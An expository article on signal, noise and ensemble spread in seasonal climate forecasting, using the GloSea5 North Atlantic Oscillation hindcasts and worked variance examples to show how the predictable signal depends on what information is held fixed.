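# Signal, noise and ensemble spread in climate forecasting: what counts as the predictable signal

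## How an ensemble forecast is made and summarised

A seasonal climate forecast consists of many runs of a computer model. A forecasting centre may run the same model twenty-four times for the coming winter, from almost identical starting conditions, and get twenty-four different winters. Forecasters call the features the runs share the signal and the differences between them the noise, but it is unclear how much forecasters can learn from either about the real winter.

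The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. A forecasting system consists of the model and the methods used to set the starting conditions, perturb them and produce the runs.

### Why forecasters run a model many times

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its state grow quickly. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008), in *Ensemble forecasting*, illustrate this with two forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, started twelve hours apart in February 2006. Their maps for the same moment were nearly identical at the outset, differed markedly after a week, and barely resembled each other after two weeks. Over 180 cases from that winter, the differences at first doubled about every two days. By day twenty, two forecasts for the same date were almost as unlike as two atmospheric states picked at random from the climate. Nobody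 can measure the starting state exactly, so a single run is a poor guide to the weather on a given day next month.

In principle, a forecaster could assign a probability to every possible starting state and calculate how those probabilities evolve. The equation for this is known, but solving it is impractical for a system of even a hundred variables, and the weather models of 2008 had at least a million. Forecasters therefore draw a sample of starting states and run the model from each. Leutbecher and Palmer note that, unlike a statistician in textbook sampling, a forecaster doesn't know the distribution to draw from and has only an estimate of how wrong the starting state might be. The scatter of the ensemble members therefore depends from the beginning on the choice of perturbations. Ensemble sampling nevertheless replaced the single best-guess forecast in medium-range weather prediction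 within about 25 years. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) traces the history of this change.

Centres make their members differ in several ways. ECMWF's user guide *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* distinguishes "burst" ensembles, whose members all start on one date from slightly altered states, from "lagged" ensembles, whose members start on different dates close together. Some systems add stochastic physics, small random changes to the model's calculations while it runs, to represent errors in the model.

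Chaos makes it impossible to forecast in November the weather on 14 January, but still allows a forecast that the winter as a whole will probably be milder than usual. This is because the ocean and the ice influence the weather above them, and they change more slowly than the atmosphere and in a partly predictable way. Their influence is small, though, and the model's errors can be as large.

This is why forecasters need hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made afterwards with the same system and with knowledge only of the starting conditions. ECMWF gives the example of a model that runs too cold. Every member of its forecast is warmer than the model's own normal, as established by the hindcasts, so the forecast is for a warm season, even though every member is colder than the observed normal. Forecasters therefore work with anomalies, or departures from a long-term average, and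 measure the forecast's anomalies against the hindcast average. Comparing the hindcasts with what happened also gives the only direct measure of the system's skill.

### The North Atlantic Oscillation

Much of the argument over signal and noise concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO). Surface pressure is usually high around the Azores and low around Iceland, and this difference, which the NAO measures, drives the westerly winds across the Atlantic. According to the Met Office's *The North Atlantic Oscillation*, a large difference (a positive NAO) brings stronger storms to northwestern Europe and raises the chance of a mild winter in northern Europe and southeastern North America. A small difference has roughly the opposite effects.

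For a long time seasonal forecasts of the winter NAO showed little skill. In 2014 Scaife, Arribas and colleagues reported much better results in *Skillful long-range prediction of European and North American winters*, using GloSea5, a forecast system run by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. They made a 24-member hindcast of each of the twenty winters from 1992–93 to 2011–12. Eight members started on each of three dates, 25 October, 1 November and 9 November, and members with the same start date differed only through stochastic physics. The 24-member average had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed NAO.

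That experiment is the running example below. The Met Office has since moved to GloSea6, which each week combines the latest three weeks of lagged starts into a 42-member forecast. Its hindcasts cover 1993–2016. An upgrade in March 2026 changed the model but not the hindcast period or the ensemble sizes.

### Mean, spread, correlation and squared error

The table below uses invented numbers to show the usual summaries and is small enough to check by hand. It covers three winters and four ensemble members, A to D. All values are NAO anomalies in hectopascals (hPa), a unit of pressure. For simplicity, the long-term averages of the forecasts and the observations are both known to be zero.

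| Winter | A | B | C | D | Ensemble mean | Spread (variance) | Observed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 1 | −11 | −5 | −5 | 18 | −8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 4 | 27 | 10 | 36 |

The ensemble mean is the average of the members for one winter, and the ensemble spread is their variance about that mean. In winter 1 the mean is −5 and the members differ from it by 0, 6, −6 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 72, and dividing by the four members gives a spread of 18. The average spread over the three winters is also 18. Many writers use the square root of the variance instead, which here is about 4.2 hPa.

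The mean squared error compares the ensemble mean with the observations. The ensemble mean missed by 3, 3 and 6 hPa, so the squared errors are 9, 9 and 36, and their average is also 18. Leutbecher and Palmer explain that the ensemble mean generally has a smaller error than a single unperturbed run because averaging filters out the features on which the members disagree.

Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The covariance here is the average, over the winters, of the ensemble mean multiplied by the observation. The products are 40, −2 and 40, so the covariance is 26. The ensemble mean has a variance of 14 and the observations have a variance of 56, so the divisor is √(14 × 56) = 28 and the correlation is 26/28, or 0.93.

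Doubling the ensemble means to −10, 2 and 8 leaves the correlation at 0.93, because the covariance and the divisor both double. The mean squared error falls from 18 to 8, because the original forecasts had the right pattern but their swings were too small. Multiplying the original means by ten also leaves the correlation at 0.93, but raises the mean squared error to 936. Forecasts can therefore have a high correlation even when their predicted swings are far too small or far too large.

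Scaife and colleagues plotted the observations, the ensemble mean and the members after dividing each by its own standard deviation. Bröcker, Charlton-Perez and Weisheimer (2023) point out in *A statistical perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox* that this scaling makes the comparison easier to see and does not change the correlation, but it does change the forecast error.

Twenty winters is also a small sample for estimating a correlation. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the GloSea5 hindcasts in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* and estimated a 95% probability that the underlying correlation lies between 0.19 and 0.68. The sample correlation of 0.62 is near the top of that range. The range depends partly on their prior assumptions about NAO skill.

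### Splitting the variance of a member

The twelve member values in the table have a variance of 32. That is exactly the variance of the ensemble mean, 14, plus the average spread, 18. In general, with *x* for a member and *m* for the ensemble mean,

Var(*x*) = Var(*m*) + Var(*x* − *m*).

This comes from writing the member *x* as *m* + (*x* − *m*). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of the two parts, so the identity holds if *m* and *x* − *m* have zero covariance. That covariance equals Cov(*x*, *m*) − Var(*m*). Bröcker and colleagues show that it is zero if the members are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels A to D would not change their joint probability distribution. Cov(*x*, *m*) is then the same for every member, so it equals its average over the members. Because the members average to *m*, that average is Cov(*m*, *m*), which is Var(*m*).

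The split holds for the average member in any such table because it is arithmetic. It also holds for each individual member if the members are exchangeable. In the table, member B has a variance of about 13 and member A about 49, a gap that could easily arise by chance over three winters. If the gap persisted over hundreds of winters, A and B would not be exchangeable, and neither would have a variance of 32.

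Forecasters can largely meet this condition by producing all the members in the same way. A lagged ensemble meets it only approximately. For example, a GloSea5 member that started on 25 October had fifteen more days to drift than one that started on 9 November.

The construction of an ensemble does not guarantee the same for the observation *y*. Var(*y*) equals Var(*m*) plus the mean squared error only if the error *y* − *m* has zero covariance with the ensemble mean. In the table the spread and the mean squared error are both 18, so the spread seems to reflect the size of the error correctly. Yet the observations have a variance of 56, not the 32 obtained by adding the mean squared error to Var(*m*). The missing 24 is twice the covariance between the ensemble mean and its error. When the forecast was strongly negative or strongly positive, the observation was even further from zero in the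 same direction, which makes the error partly predictable from the forecast. Bröcker and colleagues conclude that the differences between members and ensemble mean behave like noise, whereas the difference between observation and ensemble mean in general does not.

### The noise left in an ensemble mean

It is tempting to treat the ensemble mean as the signal, but an average of four runs, or of twenty-four, still contains some of their noise. The model signal is the part common to all members, which the ensemble mean would approach if the ensemble grew without limit. Suppose that each member is this signal plus its own noise, independent of the noise in the others. Averaging *N* members leaves the signal intact and divides the noise variance by *N*. The variance of the ensemble mean is then the signal variance plus one *N*th of the noise variance, and rearranging gives the correction:

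signal variance = variance of the ensemble mean − (spread variance ÷ *N*).

To calculate the spread in this formula, statisticians divide the sum of squares by *N* − 1 instead of *N*. Members lie closer to their own average than to the true signal, so dividing by *N* gives too small a noise variance. With this change, the table's average spread rises from 18 to 24. A quarter of 24 is 6, so the estimated signal variance is 14 − 6 = 8. Almost half the variance of the ensemble mean was noise that did not cancel.

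The correction can be similarly large for real ensembles. Bröcker and colleagues examined 25-member NAO hindcasts for 1981–2009 from SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal system. With the observed variance set to 1, the ensemble mean had a variance of 0.065 and the spread was 0.734. The correction removes about 0.03 from the ensemble mean's variance, again nearly half.

Leftover noise also pulls the ensemble mean's correlation with observations towards zero, because it adds to the mean's variance but not to the covariance. When Scaife and colleagues drew smaller subsets from their 24 members, the correlation rose with the number of members and was still rising slowly at 24. They extrapolated to a limit above 0.8 for an infinite ensemble. A hindcast with fewer members than the live forecast therefore tends to understate the live forecast's skill. SEAS5, for example, has 25 members in its hindcasts and 51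 in real time. Its successor, SEAS6, will have 101 in real time and, for November starts, 101 in the hindcasts too (Stockdale, 2026, *Implementation of SEAS6*). ECMWF planned to begin running it in parallel with SEAS5 in the last quarter of 2026.

Roberts (2026) explains in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* that the correction is right on average, but with a weak signal and few cases the estimated signal variance can be negative, or the corrected correlation can exceed 1. In the table, for example, replacing 14 with 8 gives a correlation of 26 ÷ √(8 × 56), or 1.23. Some earlier studies reset such impossible values to the nearest permissible one. Roberts would rather report them as evidence that the ensemble and the record are too small to resolve the signal. That seems the better practice, since a value reset to 1 looks like perfect skill.

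The correction also assumes that, for a given winter, the members are independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, use an urn of red and blue balls to show that draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Balls drawn without replacement are exchangeable because no position in the sequence is special, but they are not independent, because anyone who knows what the urn held at the start can infer the last ball from the others. How close a real ensemble comes to independence depends on how the forecasting centre generates it.

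### Exchangeability with the observations

The formulas for the variance split and the noise correction hold even if the model does not resemble the real climate. To treat the members as possible versions of the real winter, a forecaster must also assume that the observation is exchangeable with the members too. Bröcker and Kantz describe this as the observation behaving "like just another ensemble member". An ensemble that satisfies this assumption is reliable, meaning that its forecast probabilities match the frequencies observed over many cases.

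This assumption requires the observations to have the same long-term average and variance as the members, and to vary together with any one member as closely as two members vary together. In the invented table, the observations fail the requirements for variance and covariance. Their variance is 56, against 32 for the members, and their covariance with a member averages 26, against 8 between two different members. Three winters are too few to prove anything, but a real hindcast can show the same pattern. Forecasters measure it with the ratio of predictable components (RPC), which divides the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations by its correlation with single members. Siegert and colleagues therefore assumed in their analysis of GloSea5 that the members were exchangeable with one another but not necessarily with the observations, and used the data to judge whether the observations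 were exchangeable with the members too.

Even a perfect model can fail the test because of how forecasters process its output. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) examines the common practice of subtracting the average over all members and years from each member, and the average over years from the observations. The forecast average is taken over many more values and is less noisy, so the two sets of anomalies have different variances even if the raw forecasts and observations were exchangeable. One remedy, which Roberts adopts, is to subtract from each member its own average over the years, as is done for the observations.

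## Signal and noise defined by what is held fixed

The model signal is whatever the members have in common, so it depends on what the modeller made them share. The GloSea5 members for a given winter shared the observations available around their start dates. If the Met Office had also given every member the ocean temperatures that later occurred, the members would probably have agreed more, and some of the variation counted as noise would have counted as signal.

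### The signal as an expected value

The signal in a quantity *Y*, such as the winter NAO, is the expected value of *Y* given some information *I* about it, written E(*Y* | *I*). This is the average of *Y* over all cases in which *I* is the same. The noise is *Y* minus the signal.

As an invented example, suppose the Atlantic Ocean is in one of two states, each in half of all winters. The NAO averages +3 hPa in winters with the first state and −3 hPa in winters with the second. Within each group it varies about the group's average with a variance of 16. For a forecaster who knows the state of the ocean, the signal is therefore +3 or −3, with a variance of 9, and the noise has a variance of 16. The variance over all winters is 25, the sum of the two. This is an instance of the law of total variance:

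Var(*Y*) = Var(E(*Y* | *I*)) + E(Var(*Y* | *I*)).

The first term on the right is the variance of the signal. The second is the average variance that remains when the forecaster knows *I*. The signal's share of the variance is 9/25, or 36%.

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, proves the law of total variance by writing each variance as the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. A shorter proof uses covariance. Among winters with the same ocean state, the signal is constant and the noise averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. Because this is true for every ocean state, signal and noise have zero covariance across all winters, and their variances add.

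This follows from the definition alone and does not require exchangeable members. In the invented table of three winters, by contrast, the ensemble mean and its error varied together. If that pattern held over many winters, the ensemble mean could not be the expected value of the observation given the forecast.

### The effect of more information

Suppose the forecaster also knows the winds in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Within each ocean group, these winds raise the expected NAO by 2 hPa in half the winters and lower it by 2 hPa in the other half. The signal now takes the values +5, +1, −1 and −5 hPa, so its variance is 13. The total variance is still 25, so the noise variance falls from 16 to 12 and the signal's share rises to 52%.

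More information can never lower that share. For any ocean state, the new signals average to the old signal. The old signal is therefore the expected value of the new one given the old information, so the law of total variance applies to the new signal itself:

variance of new signal = variance of old signal + average variance of the new signal among cases with the same old information.

The last term is zero if the extra information is irrelevant, and it cannot be negative. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the result for any sequence of forecasts in which each uses all the information behind the previous one. With no information, the forecast is always the long-term average, so its variance is zero. As information accumulates, the variance grows or stays the same, up to a limit of Var(*Y*).

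This result holds on average, but in a single case new information can leave a forecaster less certain. If the noise variance were 6 in one ocean state and 26 in the other, the average would still be 16, but a forecaster who learned that the ocean was in the second state would face a variance of 26, compared with 25 beforehand. The result also assumes that forecasters use their information as well as possible. A forecasting system that handles new measurements badly can produce worse forecasts.

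### Slow variation against daily weather

*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) traces the signal-to-noise ratio in climate science to Madden's *Estimates of the Natural Variability of Time-Averaged Sea-Level Pressure* (1976). Without an ensemble, Madden used 74 years of pressure data to estimate how much a monthly average would vary from year to year if the daily weather changed but the climate did not. A month is a small sample of days, so some Januaries will have higher average pressure than others by chance. Madden called this variation "climatic noise".

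To estimate it, he needed the variance of daily pressure and its autocorrelation, which is how closely the pressure on one day resembles that on the days before. If the thirty days of a month were independent, the variance of their average would be one thirtieth of the daily variance. But high pressure tends to last for several days, so a month contains fewer than thirty independent values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daily variance is 90 and independent values come six days apart. The month then contains five of them, and the climatic noise is 90/5 = 18. If the monthly averages have a year-to-year variance of 24, daily weather does not explain the remaining 6, a quarter of the total.

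That remainder is the signal. Madden's method holds the state of the climate in a given month fixed, without specifying what determines that state. Madden later assumed, in *A quantitative approach to long-range prediction* (1981), that the remainder was potentially predictable. The word "potentially" is needed because the remainder includes the effects of anything other than daily weather, even a volcanic eruption that nobody could have foreseen.

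### Sea surface temperatures supplied to an atmosphere model

A modeller can instead hold one influence fixed. In the best-known version, the modeller runs an atmosphere model with prescribed sea surface temperatures, usually those observed in past years. Several runs for the same year use the same sea surface temperatures but start from different atmospheric states. Modellers then separate signal from noise as in the previous section, including the correction for leftover noise, and call the calculation an analysis of variance.

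Rowell, Folland and colleagues (1995), in *Variability of summer rainfall over tropical north Africa (1906–92)*, used this method to find out how much the ocean controls the July-to-September rains. They simulated ten past years between 1949 and 1990, and in almost every year the model reproduced the size and pattern of the rainfall anomalies quite well. The atmosphere's internal variability was small in all three regions they studied, the Sahel, the Soudan and the Guinea Coast. But the departures of individual months from the seasonal average hardly responded to ocean temperatures, so the model's signal was large for the seasonal average and small for these monthly departures.

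The length of the averaging period had a similar effect in a larger experiment by Chen and van den Dool (1997), reported in *Atmospheric Predictability of Seasonal, Annual, and Decadal Climate Means*. They analysed the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, a standard measure of the large-scale circulation, in thirteen 45-year runs with identical ocean temperatures. For each period they compared the maps from every pair of runs. With yearly averages, the mean correlation was 0.26 over the North Pacific and North America and 0.18 over the North Atlantic and Eurasia. With ten-year averages, the correlations rose to 0.45 and 0.34, because the longer average cancels more of the noise. They also varied greatly by decade. Over the North Atlantic and Eurasia, the mean correlation was 0.63 for 1951–60 and 0.02 for 1961–70.

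The signal in such experiments also depends on how the modellers treat everything other than the ocean. Chen and van den Dool set snow, soil moisture and sea ice to their usual values for the time of year, so year-to-year changes in them contributed to neither the signal nor the noise. The Met Office's Hadley Centre made similar runs with observed sea ice, so the effects of changing ice were part of the signal.

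Chen and van den Dool described their correlations as a theoretical or potential predictability, which a real forecast could not easily match because a forecaster doesn't know next winter's ocean temperatures. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, raise a more basic objection. In these experiments the ocean acts on the atmosphere but the atmosphere cannot act back, so it is unclear how the results apply to a climate in which each affects the other. Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, had found that large, long-lasting anomalies in sea surface temperature could arise naturally as the upper ocean's response to short-lived weather. A modeller who prescribes such an anomaly treats it purely as a cause of the weather, although earlier weather may have produced it.

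### Starting conditions in seasonal and decadal forecasts

In a seasonal forecast, the members share an estimate of the initial state of the atmosphere, ocean and land. The signal is the expected value of the forecast quantity given the observations used to make that estimate. DelSole and Tippett compare the forecast distribution, which takes those observations into account, with the climatological distribution, which does not. If the two are identical, the quantity is unpredictable from those observations.

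Predictability in this sense changes when the observations change, even if the system being forecast stays the same. DelSole and Tippett give the example of hurricanes. Before the satellite era, many went unobserved over the ocean, and forecasters struggled to predict where they would reach land. With satellites, forecasters could track such storms and predict landfall with some skill.

It also declines as the forecast extends further ahead. Tippett and DelSole, in *What is predictability?*, compare temperature forecasts for a place in Texas that started on 1 April 1999 and 1 April 2019, with eleven members for each year. The two groups were well separated for about a week. In the second week they became nearly indistinguishable, and only the daily temperature cycle remained. That cycle was the same in both years, so a forecaster could learn nothing specific to either year from it.

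This definition of predictability includes more than a signal in the expected value. If a forecast has the same mean as the climatological distribution but half the variance, it has no signal for that case. It is still informative, because it assigns a lower probability to extreme outcomes.

Decadal forecasts start from the observed state too, but over ten years the outside influences on the climate also change. DelSole and Tippett separate the two contributions by comparing three distributions: the present climate, the future climate without any knowledge of the starting state, and the forecast. For any outcome, the ratio of its probability in the forecast to its probability in the present climate is the product of two other ratios, so the logarithms add:

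log (forecast ÷ present climate) = log (forecast ÷ future climate) + log (future climate ÷ present climate).

Averaged over outcomes and starting observations, the first term on the right measures the contribution of the starting conditions, and the second measures that of the outside influences. The contribution of the starting conditions generally fades as the forecast lengthens, while that of the outside influences can grow if they keep pushing the climate in one direction.

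### Greenhouse gases and other outside influences

In climate change studies, modellers hold fixed the history of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, solar output and other outside influences. They start the runs long enough before the period of interest that shared starting conditions no longer make the runs similar. The average over many such runs estimates the forced response, which is the signal. Everything else, including slow changes in the ocean, is internal variability and counts as noise. Comparing forced responses across models raises further problems because the models respond differently to the same influences.

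A seasonal forecaster may treat the same forced warming as part of the normal climate, and so as neither signal nor noise. Forecasters get no credit for predicting that summer will be warmer than winter, because the normal climate includes that difference. Tippett and DelSole note that one can treat a known warming trend the same way. Predicting the trend is then useful but adds nothing to predictability, because the climatological forecast already includes it.

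### El Niño as signal and as noise

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Both influence weather across much of the world, and forecasters can predict them a few months ahead.

Seasonal forecasters therefore count El Niño as signal. *The ENSO Signal and The Noise*, an article on the US government site Climate.gov, describes a June 2014 forecast with 40 members, started four times a day over ten days. The ensemble mean, which was the model's estimate of the signal, showed an El Niño. But the range of predicted strengths across the members was wider than any of the official categories of weak, moderate and strong. Forecasters slightly favoured a moderate event.

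El Niño is noise for someone estimating the forced response. *Tracking El Niño* (Rood, 2014) explains that an El Niño warms the whole globe for about a year and a La Niña cools it. In a set of climate runs with different starting states, the El Niños occur in different years, so averaging the runs largely removes them. The real climate has only one history, so its El Niños remain in the record alongside the warming from greenhouse gases.

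Suppose a region's yearly temperature has a variance of 10 units. The forced response contributes 1, El Niño and La Niña contribute 2, and the weather contributes 7. These three contributions are independent.

| What the user wants to estimate | What the user knows | Signal variance | Noise variance | Signal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forced response | Outside influences | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The coming year's temperature | Outside influences and El Niño | 3 | 7 | 30% |
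| The coming year's temperature | Outside influences and half of the El Niño variance | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| The coming year's departure from a normal that includes the forced response | El Niño | 2 | 7 | 22% |

The first two users agree about how the climate works but disagree about whether El Niño counts as signal. The third is more realistic than the second, because forecasters can only partly predict El Niño. The fourth follows the convention of including the warming in the normal climate, which removes 1 unit from both the signal and the total, so the signal's share of the total is 2/9.

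The forced response's contribution of 1 also depends on the years in the record. Under steady warming, a longer record covers a wider range of forced temperatures, so the forced variance and its share would both be larger.

The normal climate used as a baseline can include more than a warming trend. DelSole and Tippett propose using an old forecast as the baseline. In the middle of a drought that lasts for decades, a forecast from a year ago would already have included the drought, so a new forecast measured against it gets credit only for what it adds about the weather during the drought. If the baseline came from long before the drought began, the new forecast would also get credit for predicting the drought itself.

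### Predictable, forced and slow

Predictable versus unpredictable, forced versus internal, and slow versus fast are three separate distinctions, and for each pair there are cases where the two separate signal from noise differently. Writers often combine them, treating the signal as predictable, forced and slow, and the noise as unpredictable, internal and fast. Siegert and colleagues, who treat the signal as an unobserved variable in a statistical model, note that it can be interpreted physically as the slowly varying part of the weather, linked to processes such as ocean circulation. The noise is then the weather that nobody can predict more than a few days ahead. That is often a good approximation for seasonal forecasts.

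A large volcanic eruption forces the climate from outside, but forecasters cannot predict eruptions years ahead. DelSole and Tippett point out that scientists still use the term "forced predictability" for the effects of eruptions, because the term refers to how the climate responds to a given influence. El Niño, by contrast, arises within the climate system, and forecasters can predict it months ahead.

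Whether variation counts as forced also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Mitchell (1976), in *An Overview of Climatic Variability and Its Causal Mechanisms*, distinguished variation that arises within the atmosphere, ocean and ice from variation caused by outside influences. El Niño is internal by this definition. Chen and van den Dool had only an atmosphere model and counted the influence of sea surface temperatures as external forcing, so El Niño was external in their experiment.

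Forced variation can be fast, like the daily cycle of temperature, which the sun drives. Some droughts last a decade or longer, and to the extent that they occur without outside influence, they are examples of slow internal variation. The ocean temperature anomalies that Frankignoul and Hasselmann studied are another example, because fast, random weather can produce slow changes in the ocean.

How quickly something changes is not a reliable guide to its predictability either. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well even though weather changes quickly. Ten-year averages change slowly, but in Chen and van den Dool's experiment, runs with the same ocean temperatures still produced different ten-year averages. A forecaster could not have predicted those differences even with perfect knowledge of the sea surface over the whole decade.

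## The latent signal in a statistical model of forecasts

A forecaster can estimate the model signal by averaging many ensemble members. The real climate produces each winter only once, so forecasters cannot average out the noise in the observations. Statisticians instead measure how closely the observations and forecasts vary together, and assume that an unobserved variable, called the latent signal, explains this shared variation.

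Siegert and colleagues used this approach to analyse the GloSea5 hindcasts. Their "signal-plus-noise model" is a statistical model made up of two equations that relate forecasts to observations. Unlike the climate model in GloSea5, it does not simulate the atmosphere or the ocean.

### Two equations with a common term

Let *y* be the observed NAO in a given winter, and let *x* be the NAO in one member of the forecast for that winter. The equations are

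*y* = *a* + *s* + ε

*x* = *b* + β*s* + η.

The constants *a* and *b* are the long-term averages of the observations and the members, respectively. If they differ, the forecasting system has a bias. The latent signal *s* takes a new value each winter, the same for the observation and every member. The constant β (beta) is the strength of the members' response to *s*. If β is 0.5, a signal that raises the observed NAO by 4 hPa raises every member by 2 hPa. The noise is ε (epsilon) in the observation and η (eta) in the members, with a separate value of η for each member.

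The signal and the two kinds of noise are independent of one another and from winter to winter. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a variance that does not change between winters.

The variances and covariances follow from these assumptions. Two members for the same winter, *x* and *x*′, share only the term β*s*, so their covariance is the variance of β*s*. A member and the observation share *s*, which is multiplied by β in the member and by 1 in the observation.

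| Quantity | Formula | GloSea5 estimate (hPa²) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the observation, Var(*y*) | Var(*s*) + Var(ε) | 67 |
| Variance of a member, Var(*x*) | β²Var(*s*) + Var(η) | 65 |
| Covariance between two members, Cov(*x*, *x*′) | β²Var(*s*) | 2.65 |
| Covariance of a member with the observation, Cov(*x*, *y*) | βVar(*s*) | 11.55 |

The last column follows from simple estimates that Siegert and colleagues made by setting the formulas equal to the values in the hindcasts.

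In general, 24 members and one observation have 325 different variances and covariances. If the members are exchangeable, these reduce to the four in the table. The model also has four unknowns, β and the variances of *s*, ε and η, so the latent signal is largely another way of writing those four numbers. It does impose one restriction. The covariance between members cannot be negative, because in the model it equals a square times a variance.

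The members are exchangeable with the observation only if *a* equals *b*, β equals 1, and the two noise variances are equal. Equal averages and equal total variances are not enough. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4, the observation's noise has a variance of 12, β is 0.5, and the members' noise has a variance of 15. The signal contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1 to each member's variance, so the total is 16 for both the members and the observation. A chart of the members' values over many winters would look like a chart of the observations. But the signal accounts for a quarter of the observed variance and only a sixteenth of a member's, so a forecaster who treated the members as possible versions of the real winter would underestimate how predictable it was.

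### Solving for the signal

Forecasters can estimate all four quantities in the table from hindcasts and then solve for the unknowns. Dividing the covariance between members by the covariance of a member with the observation cancels the signal variance and leaves β:

β = Cov(*x*, *x*′) ÷ Cov(*x*, *y*).

The signal variance is the covariance of a member with the observation divided by β, which gives

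Var(*s*) = Cov(*x*, *y*)² ÷ Cov(*x*, *x*′).

Subtracting the signal's contribution from each total variance then gives the two noise variances.

For GloSea5, β is 2.65/11.55, or 0.23, and the signal variance is 11.55²/2.65, or about 50. The observed variance is 67, so the signal accounts for 75% of it and noise for the other 25%, or about 17. The same signal contributes only 2.65 to an ensemble member's variance of 65, or 4%. If the mean of a very large GloSea5 ensemble were 1 hPa above its long-term average, the latent signal for that winter would be 1/0.23, or more than 4 hPa.

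The 75% is a measure of GloSea5's skill. As an ensemble grows, its mean approaches *b* + β*s*. The variance of this limit is β²Var(*s*), which is the covariance between two members. Its covariance with the observation is Cov(*x*, *y*), because, as Roberts shows, averaging more members does not change that covariance. The squared correlation of an infinitely large ensemble's mean with the observations is therefore

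Cov(*x*, *y*)² ÷ (Cov(*x*, *x*′) × Var(*y*)).

Multiplying this by the observed variance gives the formula for Var(*s*). In the model, the signal's share of the real climate's variance therefore equals the forecasting system's squared skill. For GloSea5 this share is 0.75, and its square root, 0.87, agrees with the limit above 0.8 that Scaife and colleagues extrapolated for an infinite ensemble. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because both figures come from the same twenty winters.

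The formula would give a signal variance of zero for a forecasting system with no skill, even if another system could predict the NAO well. Siegert and colleagues therefore describe their signal as a property of the observations and forecasts together, "not a unique property of the real world".

Bröcker and colleagues reach the same view without assuming normal distributions or a latent variable. They define the signal in the observations as the part the forecast can explain, so that the rest is uncorrelated with the forecast. This requirement fixes the scale of the signal, because the ratio of forecast to signal must equal the variance of the forecast divided by its covariance with the observation. When the forecast is the mean of an infinite ensemble, this is the formula for β.

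Bröcker and Bach define the predictable part of the observation as its expected value given the forecast, which is the signal E(*Y* | *I*) with the forecast as the information *I*. Its share of the observed variance is its squared correlation with the observations. If the expected observation rises in proportion to the ensemble mean, this share also equals the squared correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations. For the 24-member GloSea5 ensemble, the share is 0.62², or 38%, about half the 75% for an infinite ensemble. So even for a single forecasting system, the signal in the observations depends on whether it is defined as what the existing ensemble can predict or what an infinite one could.

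### Why the observations alone are not enough

The observations give one equation for two unknowns, Var(*y*) = Var(*s*) + Var(ε). An observed variance of 67 could consist of 50 units of signal and 17 of noise, or of 10 units of signal and 57 of noise. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, so both combinations would produce the same bell curve. A record of a thousand winters would determine the total more accurately but would give no information about the split.

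The covariance between members gives β²Var(*s*), the variance of the model signal. A strong latent signal with a weak response can produce the same value as a weak latent signal with a strong response, so separating β from Var(*s*) requires the covariance of the members with the observations.

A statistician can separate signal from noise using observations alone by making assumptions about how each changes over time, as Madden did with daily pressure data. *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) gives a simple version with explicit equations. In this version, each day's value is the sum of weather noise and a signal that stays constant throughout the season. Each day's noise is a fixed fraction of the previous day's noise plus a new random shock. Daily changes within a season show how large the shocks are and how quickly they fade, and the rest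 of the calculation follows Madden's.

This method needs no forecasting system, but it produces a different signal, which is only potentially predictable and excludes predictable changes within the season. The result also depends on the assumption about the noise. If some weather patterns last longer than the equation allows, the method will count part of their effect as signal.

### The estimates for GloSea5

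The figure of 75% is very uncertain because it comes from only twenty winters. Siegert and colleagues measured this uncertainty using Bayesian statistics. They began with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the unknowns were before they considered the hindcasts. They combined it with the 24-member hindcasts and the observations for 1992–2011 to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible the values were afterwards. They then drew 100,000 sets of values from the posterior and calculated the correlation and other measures of skill for each set.

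The underlying correlation is the one a 24-member ensemble would achieve over infinitely many winters. Its posterior mean was 0.42, well below the 0.62 in the hindcasts. The 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.68 excludes zero, so GloSea5 very probably had some skill.

The correlation over any twenty winters is less certain, because it also depends on chance. For a different twenty-winter period, the 95% interval was −0.09 to 0.79, so a system with real skill could appear to have none. For a new set of forecasts of the same winters, the interval was 0.11 to 0.78 and the mean was about 0.5. Siegert and colleagues attribute the higher mean to the last three winters, when the observed NAO was unusually far from its average. If so, future correlations would probably be lower than 0.62.

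The table compares the prior and posterior estimates of the model's three standard deviations. The uncertainty of each estimate is in brackets, also as a standard deviation.

| Standard deviation (hPa) | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latent signal, *s* | about 4 (2) | 4.66 (1.53) |
| Noise in the observation, ε | about 6.5 (2.5) | 6.26 (1.22) |
| Noise in a member, η | about 6.5 (2.5) | 8.03 (0.26) |

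The hindcasts contained 480 model runs, so they determined the members' noise precisely, but they changed the estimate of the latent signal much less. Squaring the posterior means gives the observations a signal variance of about 22 and a noise variance of about 39. The signal's share of the variance is a little over a third, compared with 75% for the simple estimates. Both calculations use the same equations and hindcasts, so the difference comes largely from the prior.

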